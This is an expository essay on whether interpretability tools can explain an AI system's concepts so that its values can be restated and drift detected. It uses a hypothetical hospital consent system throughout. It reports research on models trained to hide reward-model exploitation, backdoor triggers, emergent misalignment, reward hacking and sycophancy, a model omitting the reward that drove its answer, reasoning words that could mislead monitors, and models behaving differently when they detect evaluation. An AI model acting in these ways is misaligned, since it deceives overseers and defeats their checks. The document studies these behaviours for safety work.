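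Acting cautiously demands less of people, because the system can detect that its readings conflict about a patient even if nobody understands why. Averaging the readings, as the prudent CoinRun agent did, works well when one course of action can satisfy both. In CoinRun, an agent can collect the coin and then run to the end. But a record is either shared or not, so the hospital would be safer if the system shared a record only when every reading permits it.

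This protects the patients in the second state as long as the narrow reading is on the system's list. But the system refuses more requests as it learns more distinctions. If each of ten readings rules out a different 5% of requests, the system refuses half of them, including many that the staff would have had good reason to grant.

To reduce that burden, the staff would have to decide which distinctions matter, and they can't judge a distinction they don't recognise. They might well reject the broad reading if they learned that patients in the second state remember nothing of the explanation an hour later. But they couldn't learn this from the system's internal label for that state until somebody connected the label to something they can observe.

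## Can a machine's new concepts be explained well enough to restate values in them?

The hospital's staff can't judge a distinction they know only as an internal label, so someone has to explain it to them. Explanations normally use existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that these are not enough, and that people should create *neologisms*, new words for concepts that either people or the machine lacks.

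### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, even where they seem to share one, and that a familiar name can hide the difference. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, because an unfamiliar name makes people less likely to assume they know what it covers.

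They also argue that words make complicated ideas easier to use. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat a description of a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Words that stay in use also tend to have a useful level of detail. A full map of a network's connections is too detailed to help anyone state a goal, and a list of its test results is too coarse.

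Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede that people can explain anything in ordinary language given enough time, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", is therefore stronger than their argument, which supports new words more as a convenience than a necessity. They also admit that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. People can learn a concept only if it is just beyond what they already understand, as some of AlphaZero's plans were for grandmasters.

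The warning about familiar names may be the most useful part for value specifications. If the hospital's engineers label one of the system's categories "consent", readers of their reports will assume that it covers what the staff mean by the word. Calling it $\text{consent}_M$ avoids implying this, but someone still has to check whether the two meanings match.

### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

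Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model represents each item in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added a new word, trained only its embedding, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a question with a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer" ($x$), an answer that showed the intended concept ($y^+$), and the model's ordinary answer ($y^-$). Training looked for the embedding $e$ that solves

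$$\min_{e}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,L_e(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\,],$$

where $L_e$ is small when the model makes $y^+$ likely and prefers it to $y^-$. They used 2,100 such examples for each of seven simple concepts.

They then asked the model in English what the new word meant, which they call *self-verbalization*. The model had never seen a definition, but it often gave a sensible one. For a word trained on incorrect answers, it described the responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

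A sensible definition can still be wrong, so they checked the definitions with *plug-in evaluation*. They put the explanation into the request in place of the new word and measured how far the answers changed. If $b$ is the model's ordinary score on a concept, $t$ the average score of the training examples and $s$ the score with the explanation, the result is

$$\frac{s-b}{t-b}.$$

The table gives results on 100 new questions. A result of 100% means that the answers show the concept as strongly as the training examples did. To write each long description, the model answered a dozen questions about the word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into an instruction.

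| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, but the model's description of its "like" word captured only a third of the effect.

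Plug-in evaluation measures whether an explanation produces enough of one property, so an explanation can pass while misdescribing the concept in other ways. The description that scored 127% for wrong answers told the model, among other things, to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. Such replies are wrong, and they scored as more wrong than the training examples. But a person who read the description would not learn that a fluent, confident falsehood is also a wrong answer.

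An explanation can also pass a test without meaning anything to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word trained on one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Because a word like "lack" would explain nothing to a hospital committee, a test of explanations has to include the people who will use them.

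A more basic limit is that the researchers chose all seven concepts themselves. The experiment shows that a model can learn a word for a human concept and describe it back. In a separate test, they trained a word for something closer to a machine's own judgment: answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word gave impressive control over a concept that is hard to define by its content, but the test didn't require anyone to explain what those answers have in common.

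### Eliciting latent knowledge

A trained system might give explanations that suit its audience instead of accurate ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, described this danger in 2021 as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the predictor's internal activity may indicate that the diamond is gone even though the footage looks normal to a person. Developers therefore train a second system, the *reporter*, to read that activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?".

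The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor knows, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person looking at the evidence would believe. Let $a(x)$ be the true answer in case $x$ and $h(x)$ the answer a person would give. Because people label the training cases, the labels are $h(x)$. Even if the predictor knows every true answer, the two reporters disagree with the labels in

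$$\#\{x : a(x)\neq h(x)\}\ \text{ cases for the translator and } 0 \text{ for the simulator.}$$

Training therefore favours the simulator whenever people make mistakes. If developers keep only cases in which people are certainly right, the two do equally well. Developers could penalise complicated reporters to try to rule out the simulator, but the translator has to decode a large and unfamiliar predictor, so the penalty might rule out the translator instead.

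The same problem arises with the hospital's drowsy patients. If the reporter is trained on the staff's judgments, its answer to "Did this patient understand?" will be yes, and the staff will find that reassuring because it agrees with them.

Experiments have made progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched inside language models for a direction that assigned probabilities summing to one to a statement and its negation. Without using labels, they obtained answers about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy the same condition, including the opinion of a character in the text. That same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a prompt. Simple classifiers applied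 to the models' internal activity closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful conditions, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifiers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to a realistic investigation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They gave automated investigators a tool that describes the model's internal activity in English. With this tool, the investigators could identify the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible.

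In these last two experiments, the researchers had planted the hidden knowledge or behaviour themselves, so they could check the result. The knowledge or behaviour was also easy to state in English. As of 2026, the case that worried ARC remains largely untested, because nobody can score a reporter on questions that people can't answer.

### Where would a translator learn what people value?

According to one argument, people should be suspicious of even a perfect translator. Suppose a method takes a finite set of easy cases, labelled by people, and always finds a reporter that never answers yes when the true answer is no and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the set. Developers could add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again. If the method could always answer another case, it would stop only when it had answered every case correctly.

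Some cases require a decision about values. Suppose a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog's molecules would be mirrored too, so it couldn't live on any food on Earth and would starve. Whether the surgery leaves the dog "healthy" depends on what its owner cares about. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, is still a good diamond. To extend both concepts correctly, a method would need information about why mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds. If its training data contained only answers to factual questions, it is unclear where that information about values would come from.

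One reply is to apply the method only to questions with definite answers and let the reporter answer "ambiguous" to the rest. A system that plans for people could then choose outcomes in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. This removes the apparent contradiction, and nobody has turned the argument into a proof that such a method is impossible. But the reporter would still have to detect when a case has become ambiguous. Someone who had never heard of mirrored molecules would expect the dog to recover, so the system would have to detect that the owner would want to reconsider the word "healthy" in this case.

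The reply does suggest that a translator should answer some questions and people should decide others. "Will this patient remember the explanation in an hour?" has a definite answer, which a translator could learn to report. But "Did this patient consent?" may depend on a decision the hospital has yet to make. If so, relying on the translator's answer would settle the matter without anyone's approval.

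### Anthropic's caution about what Claude says

The most direct way to learn what a language model knows is to ask it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for caution about asking Claude whether it believed, during a task, that someone was testing it. The question may prompt Claude to draw a conclusion it had not drawn while working. The answer also depends on Claude reporting honestly, which a deceptive model would not do. They add that researchers cannot compare the answer with the model's true belief, because they cannot observe that belief.

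The reasoning Claude writes out can also be incomplete. In a toy test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. But if Claude can leave out what decides its answer, its account of how it interprets "consent" is weak evidence of what it will treat as consent.

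### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead read the internal activity directly, using a *natural language autoencoder*. It consists of two adapted copies of the model. The *verbalizer* turns the activity $h$ at one point in a text into a short English description, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activity from that description alone. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activity, the score is

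$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always returns the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method doesn't reward descriptions for matching people's beliefs, so it avoids the pressure that produces a human simulator. But its objective doesn't require readable English either. To get readable descriptions, the researchers first trained the system on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed, from the text alone, what a model reading it would be "thinking about". They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating an observer's guesses, though the observer is Claude rather than a human.

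*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those guesses matter, using a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. An autoencoder trained with deliberately false guesses scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible. As the normal version got better at reconstruction, its share of plausible statements also fell, from 21% to 7.6%. The scores may be close because both versions correctly quoted the last word of the passage, which carries much of the information the reconstructor needs.

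Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably better. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at several points in the text.

The underlying problem, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the right activity, which it can do without describing that activity correctly. A hospital bed number is likewise enough to find a patient without indicating what is wrong with them. Šekrst and Geld also worry about how people will interpret the method, which Anthropic announced to general readers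 in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) under the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who took that subtitle literally might treat a description as the model's testimony about its own thoughts.

Two measurements support their argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing one word or word fragment in a description moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction missed the true activity by 22 degrees. A one-word change could reverse a claim, for example by adding "not". Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, flipped 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because his test missed most cases of a topic known to be present. Still,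 the descriptions evidently succeed mainly by conveying the gist.

In artificial data where he knew the truth, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false statements that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. When he substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the codes mostly stopped working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in Claude's autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Both results could be right, because Dingeto's systems were far simpler. Substituting a separate reader is still a good test for any explanation that one machine produces and another scores.

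The better evidence for the method comes from checks outside it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of the odd-number test and added the resulting difference to the model's activity. The model then chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the altered state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers, since all three would respond in the same way.

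The distinctions that matter for values may be among those the descriptions leave out. Suppose a distinction shifts the model's activity by a distance $d$ in a fraction $p$ of cases. It then accounts for

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

of the variance. A distinction that applies to one patient in a thousand contributes about 250 times less than an equally large one that divides patients evenly, so the verbalizer gains very little on average from mentioning it. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer of the model. And some information may be "unverbalizable", as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe, even though other techniques can detect it.

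### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A second Anthropic method looks for the words a model is inclined to use, whether or not it uses them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later. The measurement averages over a thousand texts, so that it captures what the activity generally disposes the model to say:

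$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the activity at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and reading off the result gives a ranked list of words. The paper uses the term *J-space* for the part of the model's activity that a few such words can describe.

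These words can reveal things the model doesn't write. During safety tests, they sometimes included "fake" and "fictional". In a model trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". The model also seems to use the J-space for more complex reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it, the model struggled with such reasoning but still wrote fluently.

However, most of the model's internal features lie outside the J-space, and the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. A truly new concept has no such item, so the lens could at best show a cluster of familiar words around it, and people would have to work out what those words have in common. Adding a new word, as Hewitt and colleagues do, wouldn't be enough, because their models can read new words but can't produce them. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a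 representation from interpreting it, and both of Anthropic's methods can succeed at the first but fail at the second.

### From an explained concept to an amended value

Suppose researchers find that the hospital's system distinguishes two states of sedation. They could use this discovery to write a better consent rule in five steps.

1. They give the unfamiliar state a neutral name, such as "state B", and collect patients on both sides of the boundary. A name like "confused" would suggest an answer before anyone had looked.
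2. They propose an explanation in terms that the staff can check, along with plausible rivals. Patients in state B might forget what they have just heard, or they might simply be older than the others.
3. They test the explanation on people and on the system. Staff use it to predict how the system will classify 20 new patients, half of them in state B. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The sample should include patients about whom the rival explanations disagree, such as young patients who forget. Researchers also alter the internal pattern and check that the system's decisions change as the explanation predicts.
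4. The people responsible for the rule decide how it should treat patients in state B.
5. Developers change the rule, retrain the system, and test it on patients near the boundary.

The intervention in the third step matters because it can show that an explanation is wrong without relying on the explanation's own score. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier Anthropic experiment as their standard. Researchers thought that Claude Haiku 3.5 worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. They tested this by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

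For the fourth step, let $T$ be the patients who ticked the box and $B$ those in state B. The old rule gave every tick the same weight, $w$. The new one can use two weights:

$$V(x)= w_1\,\mathbf{1}[x\in T\setminus B] + w_2\,\mathbf{1}[x\in T\cap B].$$

Setting $w_2=w_1$ keeps the old rule, and setting $w_2=0$ means a tick from a patient in state B doesn't count. The explanation doesn't determine $w_2$, so the hospital has to choose it.

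Where possible, the written rule should mention something observable, such as whether the patient can repeat the explanation an hour later. A rule that refers to an internal pattern can stop working when the system changes. Dingeto found that the accuracy of classifiers fitted to a model's activity fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps of training, although newly fitted classifiers could still recover the information. He also proposes training a model to keep chosen content easy to read. This worked in small models with little loss of performance, but someone has to choose the content in advance, so the method can preserve a concept people already understand and can't discover a new one.

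The J-space paper describes an unusual way to train a value into a model. The researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when no one interrupted it, although the researchers had not trained that behavior directly. Removing the newly trained representations largely undid the improvement. A hospital might use the same technique to teach its system the amended rule, but it would still have to test what the system does with sedated patients, because a model can state a rule correctly and still apply it to the wrong cases.

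The staff and the system must agree on which patients are in state B, a factual matter that the prediction test can settle. The people with authority over the rule must agree on how to treat those patients, and they should involve patients in that decision because the rule exists to protect them. Engineers can explain what the system distinguishes and what a change would require, but this gives them no special authority over what counts as consent.

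The system's agreement is weak evidence that the restated values are right. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training shapes that endorsement. Disagreement can be more informative. If the hospital's system objects that the new rule would exclude a group of patients who do understand, the staff can check whether it would.

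Whoever approves the change should record the reason for it and the cases they based it on. If the system later starts accepting ticks from patients in state B, the hospital can tell whether someone revised the rule or the system's values drifted.

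## Do the values of trained models drift as their concepts change?

Suppose the hospital's amended rule works for a year, and then the system starts accepting ticks from patients in state B as consent again, although nobody has changed the rule. Its values have drifted, and the repair depends on what changed. To find out, researchers can compare the system's internal representations, its groupings (which patients it counts as having consented) and its choices (whose records it shares) before and after the drift.

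Representations can change while groupings stay the same, which would explain why Dingeto had to refit his classifiers as training continued. Choices can also change while groupings stay the same. Suppose training changes the weight a system gives to consent from $w$ to $w'$, and the extension of its concept from $E$ to $E'$. The change in how it scores a patient $x$ is

$$\Delta V(x) = w\,\big(\mathbf{1}[x\in E']-\mathbf{1}[x\in E]\big) + (w'-w)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in E'].$$

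The part multiplied by $w$ comes from regrouping patients, and the part multiplied by $w'-w$ comes from caring more or less about consent.

Researchers can ask the system to classify cases as well as act on them, to tell whether its concept of consent has changed or it gives consent less weight. Suppose it used to count 10 of 100 sedated patients as consenting and shared those 10 patients' records. If it now counts 60 as consenting and shares 60 records, the change in its concept would account for the drift. If it still counts 10 as consenting but shares 60 records, it now gives consent less weight.

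Even the first result wouldn't show that the concept changed before the choices did. Training that rewarded sharing might have changed the choices first, and only then led the system to classify more patients as consenting. To show that a change in the concept caused the change in choices, researchers would have to alter the concept themselves, or hold it fixed, and see whether the choices changed.

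### How training shifts the positions a model takes

Most studies of value drift measure choices or stated opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through two stages of training: *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and *preference optimisation*, in which it learns from comparisons between answers. At intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and found 92% agreement.

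Fine-tuning had large effects early in training. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and GPT-3.5, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers mainly use such datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody decided on these changes.

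Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation with standard datasets causes little or no further drift, but not all their figures support this. On climate change, one common dataset raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with one algorithm and 0.27 with another. Both increases were larger than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration.

They suspected that standard datasets have weak effects because the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style. They therefore wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, the result depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53. SIMPO, which largely stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead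 by a set margin, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) left it unchanged. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,z)] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model at the end of fine-tuning, and $D$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the model loses by moving away from $\pi_0$. Identical preferences can therefore leave a model with different values, depending on an algorithm that developers may have picked for its speed or stability.

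These measurements can't show whether any concept changed. A model that moves from neutrality to supporting immigration may now give migrants' interests more weight, or it may now classify the question as one that calls for an opinion. It may also have picked up the tone of its examples, since GPT-3.5 often avoided taking sides.

Drift can also occur when people supply almost no labels. *Consistency training* pushes a model to give similar answers to related prompts, whether or not the answers are good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven such methods on 108 open models fine-tuned to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani present evidence that the main cause may be a shift in the training data when models generate their own labels.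 Counting flattering answers doesn't show whether a more sycophantic model has widened its concept of helpfulness to include agreeing with the user or just agrees more often.

### Preferences and goals without further training

A model's values can drift only if they were fairly stable to begin with. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices were consistent enough for a utility function to describe them, and larger models were more consistent. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers about cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions. Forcing a choice can also make an indifferent model appear to have a preference.

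Both findings could be right if a model's choices are consistent within one format but differ between formats. Anyone measuring drift should therefore ask the same questions in several formats at each stage. If rewording the questions moves a score by ten points, a ten-point change after training is not evidence of new values.

An agent can also drift from its goal during a long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them towards a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as their context grew and they became more prone to repeating patterns in it.

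The agents' weights stayed fixed, so training cannot have changed their concepts. A long context might still change how a model applies a concept, but repetition explains the result without such a change. These models are also well behind today's, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a current agent would keep to its goal.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task can also make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 chosen in advance.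 Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model's behavior depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its content.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models' internal features before and after such training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misconduct, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity also predicted whether a model would misbehave. Training on a few hundred benign examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

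That repair may be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further benign training stopped the misconduct on general tests but not on prompts resembling the original training data. To find out whether a model has recovered, developers should therefore test it in the setting where it learned to misbehave.

The effect is also less widespread than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it recurred in GPT-4o but appeared consistently across training runs with different random seeds in only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier might prevent much of the misalignment.

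### Did the misaligned models' concepts change?

According to the leading explanation, these models learn to play a different character. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects a helpful assistant. A malicious author is more likely than a competent assistant to write insecure code, so training on such code teaches the model to act like the malicious author. If this is right, the model's conduct changes because it draws on a character it could already represent. Its concept of harm need not change, because a malicious character can also know what is harmful.

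Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. He did this in four unrelated domains and found a few directions in the model's activity for each. The sets of directions overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions, so the model had a largely shared representation of reckless speakers before any harmful fine-tuning.

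He then removed this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, he added the pattern to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the pattern removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random pattern of the same size removed | 27.5% |
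| Original model with the pattern added at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

Adding a random pattern of equal strength to the original model produced no misalignment. Timing also mattered, since removing the non-random pattern from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

This is unusually direct evidence that a representation causes a change in conduct, and the representation existed before the change. *Knowingly Wrong* also reviews similar evidence from Soligo and colleagues, who found that training on different narrow datasets shifted models in nearly the same internal direction. Training therefore seems to have caused the drift by making an existing concept more influential, without requiring a new one.

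A serious weakness of the experiment is that fine-tuning with the pattern removed also failed to teach the narrow behaviour, which fell from about 90% to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad adviser, in which case it blocked the narrow behaviour as well as its spread. The random pattern matched the real one in size but not in how much of the model's activity it carried. When Nadaf trained the same model on insecure code, it misbehaved no more often than when he trained it on the educational version. That fits the finding that insecure code has consistent effects only in much larger models, but it means his main results come from training on bad advice, not on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues originally studied.

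Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of cases, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

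Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Both sets of texts contained similar ideas, so learning new ideas about villainy doesn't easily explain the misconduct. A more plausible explanation is that a model changes its conduct when the training text shows how it should answer. The two sets may also have differed in other ways, such as how concentrated the relevant material was, so the comparison isn't decisive.

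*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model favours a darker character and that its internal model of characters also collapses. This collapse is closer to a change of concepts. If the model could no longer tell a careful adviser from a reckless one, it would have lost the distinction, not just started to ignore it.

To help choose between these accounts, researchers could show a misaligned model its own advice, attributed to someone else, and ask whether the advice is harmful. If the model has only adopted a different character, it should often recognise the harm, at least when the question gives it no reason to lie. If it confidently calls the advice harmless, and internal measurements support that answer, its concept of harm may have changed. The answer alone wouldn't be enough, because a model playing a dishonest character might misreport what it represents.

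### Words that drift while they still work

Research on communication gives clearer evidence that training can change what words convey. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate the English into German. When further training rewarded only the quality of the German, the English moved away from ordinary English, because it had to be useful only to the second agent. The best remedy combined a reward for natural-sounding English with a requirement that the messages fit pictures of what they described, since a sentence can be good English and still not describe the picture.

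Lu and colleagues (2020) proposed another remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. At intervals, a copy of the original model learns from the messages of the agent that has been practising the task, then replaces that agent. This is meant to pass on the new skill without the drift.

Something similar has appeared in large models. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that OpenAI's o3 used familiar words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" in strange ways in its written reasoning. A monitor who gave these words their usual meaning could misread the reasoning without noticing.

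None of this shows that values changed. The translation agents pursued the same goal throughout, and their English drifted because the drift served that goal. But if a rule relied on a word whose meaning had drifted, people could keep reading the rule the same way while the system applied it to different cases.

### Can anyone guarantee that a frozen system stays aligned?

Developers can stop changes of this kind by freezing a model's weights, but Spizzirri argues that this isn't enough. He announces a theorem that if developers train a system, freeze it and then monitor it only through a proxy, nobody can guarantee that it stays aligned with the true target across the different mixes of cases it might handle in use. He leaves the proof to a companion paper, so the theorem's exact assumptions matter more than its wording suggests.

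A version of the claim is easy to prove. Suppose two possible targets agree on every case the proxy covers but disagree on some other case. Whatever a frozen system does in that case is wrong by at least one of the targets. If deployment consists mostly of such cases, good results on the proxy don't guarantee good results in deployment.

This argument depends on allowing any deployment distribution at all. Suppose the system fails the proxy in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test cases, and the proxy is wrong about the true target in a fraction $\delta$. If no kind of case is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in testing, then

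$$\text{true failure rate} \le k(\varepsilon+\delta).$$

Suppose the hospital's system passes every test, and the proxy is wrong only about sedated patients, who make up one in a thousand. In another hospital where each kind of patient is at most twice as common ($k = 2$), the system fails at most 0.2% of the time. In a ward where everyone is sedated, $k$ is 1,000 and the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

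Conditions like the limit on $k$ make guarantees possible. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) derives some for systems trained on many requirements at once, but they hold only relative to the proxies that developers have chosen. The essay *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* works out how closely an agent's value function must match the human one to rule out catastrophe when alignment happens only once. Neither approach contradicts the theorem as Spizzirri states it, because both assume restrictions that the theorem does not.

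It is also doubtful that freezing the weights causes the problem. In the simple proof, a system that kept learning would do no better if all its feedback came from the same proxy, because that feedback can't identify the right target. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass every static test and become misaligned after a single update, even one on harmless data. Spizzirri calls a system closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, whether or not its weights are still changing, so a theorem about frozen weights wouldn't show that the open systems he favours are safer.

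Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a related result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, assuming a finite set of tests and a system that can respond to signs that someone is testing it. Under these assumptions, good behaviour on the tests shows only that the system belongs to a group of possible systems that all behave well on them, some of which behave differently elsewhere. As a small example, he trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when it only implied one. The theorem limits what behaviour alone can establish, so evidence from inside the model could still show more.

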